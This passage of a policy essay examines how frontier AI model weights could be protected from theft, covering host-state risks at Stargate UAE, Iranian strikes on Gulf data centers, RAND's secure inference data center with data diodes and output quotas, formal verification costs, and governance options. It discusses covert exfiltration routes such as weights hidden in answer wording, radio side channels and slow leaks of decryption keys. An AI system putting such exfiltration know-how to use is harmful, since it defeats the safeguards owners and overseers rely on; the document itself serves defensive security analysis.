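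G42 (2026) has proposed "Digital Embassies", in which a government keeps legal authority over its data wherever the servers are. OpenAI could ask for the same treatment for its weights in Abu Dhabi. This would help against a court order, but it would do little to stop a guard from letting an intruder into the data center.

### When the host state is the threat

A host government has legal power over the site, so it can steal model weights with fewer people and less time and money than RAND's attacker classes assume. It could send inspectors, demand keys, or order local staff to cooperate and keep quiet. The UAE is not usually counted among the most capable hacking states, but it may not need that level of skill to take weights from a cluster on its own territory.

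The man who controls Stargate UAE's landlord is also the country's national security adviser, so the state might not need a formal order to get the landlord's cooperation. No public evidence suggests that he or G42 plans to take OpenAI's weights, and doing so would put the country's chip supply at risk. But SL5 is supposed to hold against strongly motivated attackers who are willing to take risks, so it can't depend on the host's continued goodwill.

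SL5 also requires protection equal to that for Top Secret/SCI. The United States keeps such material abroad in places such as embassies and military bases, where the host has agreed to limits on its own access. A leased commercial building has no such status. Only the two governments could agree to grant it, so Oracle can't protect a cluster from the host state on its own, even with better guards.

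Local staff are also easy to pressure. Most workers in the UAE are foreigners whose right to stay depends on the state, and their home governments can put pressure on their families. Oracle could fly in vetted Americans for the most sensitive jobs, but the UAE decides who gets a visa, and a site of 97,000 chips needs people to replace broken parts every day.

Much of the concern about G42's present links comes from its history with China. US lawmakers questioned its investments and dealings there, and it cut ties with Chinese companies in November 2023. The ban on Chinese nationals is stricter than most US employers could easily impose under anti-discrimination law, but it would not exclude someone of another nationality whom Chinese intelligence had recruited.

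G42 also says that all its hardware was made in Western countries. That can't be true of Nvidia's processors, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, so G42 presumably means it avoids Chinese suppliers. Avoiding them makes a Chinese backdoor less likely, but it doesn't meet SL5's rule on recommended suppliers.

A seizure of the site would be easier to notice than secret copying of the weights. If the government took over the site during a dispute, OpenAI could stop sending new models and refuse to release decryption keys to the machines there. That would protect the stored weights but not those already decrypted on running servers. A lab would want to shut these servers down remotely within seconds, and OpenAI has asked for "kill switches" meant to do this. The government would want to keep the servers running, and it would have physical access to them, which today's confidential computing doesn't withstand.

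A secret copy might do more damage over time, because the lab would keep sending improved versions to the site and the thief could take each one.

### The argument for building there

Supporters of the Gulf projects see them as a way to compete with China. CSIS' *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes the view that the UAE is a "swing state" that could use American or Chinese technology. In this view, if the United States offers better chips with conditions attached, the UAE will accept the conditions and move away from China. If the United States refuses, the UAE might build with Chinese equipment, and Washington would have no say in how the clusters were run.

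G42's behavior supports this argument. It dropped its Chinese partners before it got the Microsoft investment and the advanced chips, and it built its security system to meet the terms of US licenses. The Commerce Department adds that the UAE helped the United States in the war with Iran and has invested more than $1 trillion in the American economy. US labs also get access to money and electricity that are scarce in the United States.

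Critics worry that the technology will leak anyway, including the "China hawks" whom Emirati officials are trying to reassure, according to Semafor. The conditions have also loosened quickly. The US government left G42 out of the first chip approvals in October 2025, and nine months later it let the company import chips without a license. Chips already in Abu Dhabi are hard to take back. The US government keeps some leverage because G42 will want newer chips every year or two, but it will have less if American labs come to depend on Gulf money and electricity.

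The supporters' argument is stronger for chips than for weights. American influence depends on Emirati agencies and companies using American technology, and they can do that with models that a lab is prepared to lose. The argument doesn't require a lab to train its next model or store unreleased weights there. A lab could serve older models from Abu Dhabi and keep newer ones in the United States, but the UAE would then not get the most advanced models that Ellison described.

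### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The war began in February 2026 with US and Israeli strikes on Iran. The next day, Iran launched drones at American data centers in the Gulf, according to The Wall Street Journal. Reuters counted two damaged Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water used to fight fires caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military.

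The effects lasted for months. On 15 September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE availability zones. (A zone is one or more data centers with power and cooling separate from those of other zones in the region.) Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes permanent losses in both countries. Amazon said most customers had resumed work in other regions by using backups or copying data they could still reach. It was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service.

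In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked. In July, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

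Amazon has described damage and lost data at these sites, but not theft. RAND's security levels cover theft, so a cluster could meet SL5 and still be easy to bomb. Destruction of model weights would also harm OpenAI less than theft, because it would have other copies and could serve customers from elsewhere, whereas it could never undo a theft. Keeping extra copies limits the harm from bombing but increases the risk of theft.

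A strike could still make theft easier. Firefighters and repair crews would have to enter halls normally open only to vetted people, and the alarms and cameras might not be working. Drives might survive in the rubble, so encrypting them and keeping the keys abroad matters even more in a war zone than at a site in Texas.

The UAE has responded by changing its plans. Sources told Reuters that the first phase would continue with some protection against air attacks, while the rest of the campus would probably become a network of smaller sites around the country. Officials were considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

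Dispersal makes sense as a defense against missiles, but it makes SL4 and SL5 harder to meet because each site would need its own guards, vetted technicians and inspections. Training one model across several sites would also break the SL5 draft's single-facility rule. Underground halls are better for both missile defense and security, since rock stops blast and weakens the radio signals that SL5's shielding is meant to contain. Mountain sites also tend to have few entrances to guard, although in the UAE the host state would still control them.

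## RAND's 2026 design for a purpose-built SL5 data center

Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle designed their clusters to be large, quick to build and easy to run, so they would have to add most SL5 measures afterward. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a secure inference data center (SIDC), a building used only to run a finished model for approved users while keeping its weights from the most capable states.

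RAND states that companies can build SIDCs today with proven technology. "Proven" here describes the components rather than a completed building, and RAND recommends beginning detailed design and prototyping.

### One question and its answer

An SIDC consists of separate zones called realms that each do a small part of the work. Data moves between realms only by fixed protocols that engineers have formally verified. An intruder who takes over one realm still has to get through a verified gate to reach the next.

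The links are data diodes, devices that can physically carry data in only one direction. For example, a diode can be an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) explains that a firewall is no substitute because an attacker who finds a flaw in its software can change its rules. A diode doesn't have this weakness, since no software flaw can turn its receiver into a transmitter.

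Suppose an analyst at an emergency agency asks the model which of several dams is most likely to fail in a flood. The steps below show in simplified form how an SIDC could handle the question.

1. The analyst types the question at a terminal outside the protected area. A computer there checks who is asking and puts the question into a fixed format with a maximum length.
2. The question crosses a diode into the facility. The terminal gets no confirmation, because nothing can travel back along that link.
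3. A small verified device checks the format and discards anything that doesn't match.
4. The model's servers read the question and write an answer. They have no other connection to the outside, and nobody has changed their software since the site opened.
5. A second verified device checks the answer's format and length. It holds the answer back if the site has used up its quota of outgoing data.
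6. The answer crosses a second diode and reaches the analyst.

A single data diode could block either all outbound traffic or all inbound traffic. A site that receives questions and returns answers needs traffic in both directions, so it can't fully guarantee either. But an attacker has to enter by one route and take data out by another, so the designers know exactly where to put their strongest checks.

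The outgoing check can confirm that an answer is text of the permitted length, but a tampered server could still hide pieces of the weights in the wording. The quota limits how quickly weights could leak this way. For a two-terabyte model, SL4's suggested cap allows about 137,000 answers a day of 500 tokens each. A server that hid one byte of weights in every 100 bytes of text would need 2,000 years to send out the whole model. Filling every answer with weights would reduce that to 20 years, but the analysts would notice that their answers were gibberish.

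The same layout reduces the risk from the hardware supply chain. A hidden circuit in an accelerator could still corrupt answers, but to steal the weights it would have to get them past the outgoing check or transmit them by radio, which SL5's shielding is meant to block. The security of an SIDC therefore depends less on thousands of complex chips and more on a few simple devices that are much easier to inspect.

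### Why RAND's verdict changed

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". That judgment covered everything a lab does with its weights, including training and research, while an SIDC only runs a finished model. Its weights don't change, researchers don't need to open them, and users can wait for an answer. A training run needs new code, new data and frequent repairs, and nearly all of these conflict with an SIDC's rules.

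The security module that RAND proposed in 2024 for holding production models still seems some way from being ready. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues ranked a similar device, the "secure weight module", eighth in importance on their research agenda. An SIDC uses a whole building for much the same purpose, and RAND believes the parts needed to build one are already available.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and it recommends SIDCs for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The two verdicts are therefore compatible. A lab can't train or sell its models at SL5 today, but it could plausibly build a site that runs one model for a small group of users.

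### Purpose-built or adapted

Comer and Young (2026) reached a similar design by a different method in their March talk, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They used STPA, a safety engineering technique, to start from the losses they wanted to prevent rather than from a list of threats. They described a generic data center as a series of steps, cut every step and feature that its purpose didn't need, and worked out how each remaining part had to behave. Then they repeated the process in more detail.

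The design resembles a factory that takes in a few inspected materials and sends out one product. It tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software without networking, and keeps very few people on site. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose design has "limited upside".

A good argument for that conclusion is that each added control is usually another piece of software with its own flaws, guarding features the site may not need. An attacker can try to evade monitoring on a remote login system, but can't use remote login at all if the operator has removed it. But the talk reports a design judgment, not a test of the two approaches against the same attackers. Comer also works at RAND, so the talk isn't independent support for RAND's design.

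*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, is more optimistic about existing buildings. It considers how inspectors could enforce an AI treaty in a data center whose owner might be cheating, even by hiding hardware inside the servers. It argues that defenses become much cheaper if the inspectors tolerate very slow leaks.

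A slow leak is a greater risk to the decryption key than to the weights themselves. At five kilobits per second, a two-terabyte weight file would take about a century to leave the site, while a 256-bit key would take a twentieth of a second. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage, so a thief who already had that file would need only the key. A retrofitted site that tolerates small leaks would therefore have to guard its encrypted copies almost as carefully as the running model.

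### What a hyperscaler would give up

An SIDC conflicts with much of what makes a hyperscaler efficient. The table combines RAND's constraints with the choices made by Comer and Young.

| Usual practice | What rules it out | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared administration | No networking | One team and one set of tools for every site |
| Rapid updates | Fixed software | The ability to fix a flaw everywhere within hours |
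| Standard buildings | Custom, special-purpose design | Construction speed and bulk purchasing |
| Remote repair | No networking and few people on site | Specialists who can log in from anywhere |
| Constant availability | Tolerance of delays and interruptions | The uptime that cloud customers pay for |

Amazon and Microsoft already give up some of this in their classified regions, which have separate staff and networks. But those regions offer many public cloud services, while an SIDC would offer only one service.

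Keeping the software unchanged seems to break RAND's own rule requiring critical updates within seven days at SL3 and above. A site with fewer features should need fewer fixes, but it will need some, and AI models are now good at finding the flaws that remain. The operator could verify a new version and then replace all the software at once from a disk, but it would have to prepare well in advance to finish within a week.

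The operator can reduce the need for repairs by leaving broken servers in place. If 5 percent of servers failed each year, 86 percent would still be working after three years, so an operator that installed 17 percent more servers than it needed could run the site for that long without replacing any. This works much better for inference than for training, because each query uses only a few servers, while a single failure can halt a training run across a whole cluster.

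### What formal verification costs now

RAND's design depends on engineers proving that its gates work, and such proofs used to take an enormous amount of labor. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a machine). Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code and a proof that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the work took 20 person-years.

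That is about 435 lines per person-year. At the same rate, verifying a gate with 2,000 lines of code would take less than five person-years. Leading labs' codebases can have billions of lines, according to Nevo, and verifying one billion would take 2.3 million person-years. Verification was therefore already practical for an SIDC's gates, but not for an ordinary cluster's software.

AI has since greatly reduced the work of writing the proofs. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026)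 reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A small, trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to read the whole proof.

The project turned existing tests, which try many inputs and look for a crash, into mathematical statements and proved them for every input up to 64 megabytes. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that testing had missed, including some that could let an attacker overflow a program's memory. The proofs apply to the machine instructions that the processor runs, so they also cover errors introduced when a compiler translates the programmer's code.

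But the proofs guarantee much less than seL4's does. They mostly show that a program has no memory errors, and a program without them could still send the weights to the wrong address. They also cover only single-threaded test programs, which do one thing at a time, while an AI cluster runs a vast number of tasks in parallel. The test programs run on RISC-V, a type of processor that few data center servers use. The project went further in a few cases. For example, Claude proved that the compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published specification.

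As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which researchers asked an AI system to formalize a false claim: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45. The system's version required *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable.

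A proof that a gate never releases the weights would be equally worthless if it assumed that every request was zero characters long. That mistake would be easy to spot, but subtler ones are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which specifications written by leading models scored nearly 100 percent for grammar but about 46 percent for matching the real code. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a commercial reason to stress the need for experts, but other researchers produced the benchmark.

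An SIDC has an advantage here because its specification can be short enough for people to read and debate, such as "Send only text, at most 2,000 bytes, and at most 137,000 times a day." But proofs about the gate's software hold only if the hardware works as described, so someone also has to verify the circuits and check that the factory built them correctly.

### Who would set the standard

No official standard exists yet for an SIDC or any other high-security AI data center. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for sites that train AI models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for new standards, and Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, is an early result. NIST accepted public comments on it until 25 September.

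Guo and Tomlinson's draft adapts NIST's earlier work on supercomputers and offers basic recommendations. Like RAND, they advise operators to build in security and verification from the start. But they also assume a busy site with many users, outside data sources and frequent model updates. They respond to that complexity with more monitoring, while RAND's design removes most of it. The guidance is voluntary for private companies and doesn't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve it.

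The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works on advanced AI, is preparing a broader standard. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a July workshop includes talks on CAISI's planned framework, a RAND standard for SL3 and the SL5 Task Force's draft. Amazon sent a speaker, who also led a session on computing infrastructure. The agenda lists no speakers from Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI or Anthropic, though their staff may have attended.

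A standard also needs someone to enforce it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied seven US systems of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then compared four options for AI:

| Option | Main pressure to comply | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
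| Law enforced by a new government institute | Penalties, up to suspending operations | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Loss of government business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Market forces | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments. The researchers consider the law the best option for protection against state attackers, because voluntary rules must be mild enough to attract companies. But federal approval may suit a first SIDC better. RAND expects it to be used mainly for national security and emergency response, so government agencies would be the natural customers. They could require SL5 in their contracts without waiting for Congress.

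All four options target AI developers. To inspect a dedicated cluster, an inspector would also need access to the operator's buildings and, at Abilene, to Crusoe's. A law would therefore have to name operators and landlords, or make the developer responsible for arranging the inspector's access.

### A national sprint and its critics

Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, proposed in 2025 that the US government lead a two- to three-year push toward SL5. The White House would coordinate it. The defense research agency DARPA would fund work on verification and secure hardware, and the Defense or Energy Department would build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. RAND's SIDC closely matches these pilots. Full-scale sites would follow. The government would own them and operate them with private companies, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

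Cost is an obvious objection, because Nevo expects the full-scale sites to require tens of billions of dollars. At the $38 million per megawatt that Amazon has budgeted for government capacity, $20 billion would buy about 530 megawatts, half of what New Carlisle has now. Nevo justifies public money by arguing that a company bears only part of the harm if a state steals or sabotages its model, so it will spend too little on prevention.

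A pilot could be far cheaper. SL4's suggested cap limits the output of a site with a two-terabyte model to about 800 tokens per second, and one modern rack can probably generate text that fast. More computing power would help only if the model did a lot of reasoning that stayed on site. Most of a small pilot's budget would therefore go to design, verification and construction rather than chips.

Companies also worry about falling behind rivals that skip these precautions. Nevo replies that the sprint would only create an option. Researchers would develop the tools now, and labs or the government would use them if AI became important enough to national security. That works well for software and chip designs, which can be stored until someone needs them, but less well for buildings. Even Amazon's standard halls at New Carlisle took 22 months from foundations to operation, so somebody has to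 pay for a secure site long before knowing whether it is necessary.

For this reason, Nevo suggests using the pilots as emergency shelters for models found to be critical only after training. By then, such a model has spent months on an ordinary cluster, and possibly in several cloud marketplaces. Moving it would prevent later thefts but would not undo an earlier one, which the lab might not know about. A shelter is most useful if the lab can recognize a dangerous model during training and move it before making other copies.

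The government's role could also give it power over the labs. Under Nevo's plan, the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months to test their defenses. These agencies are better at this than any private tester, but they would also learn how to break in. If a lab's strongest model were in a government-owned building, the lab would have little leverage in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, even if it kept the decryption keys.

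A privately owned SIDC would avoid some of this. The lab could hire an operator, publish the gates' specification and let outside experts check the proofs without giving an agency access to the weights. It would still need government help to vet the staff on site, but an agency would only have to check 20 people instead of 1,000, and the lab could keep ownership of the building.
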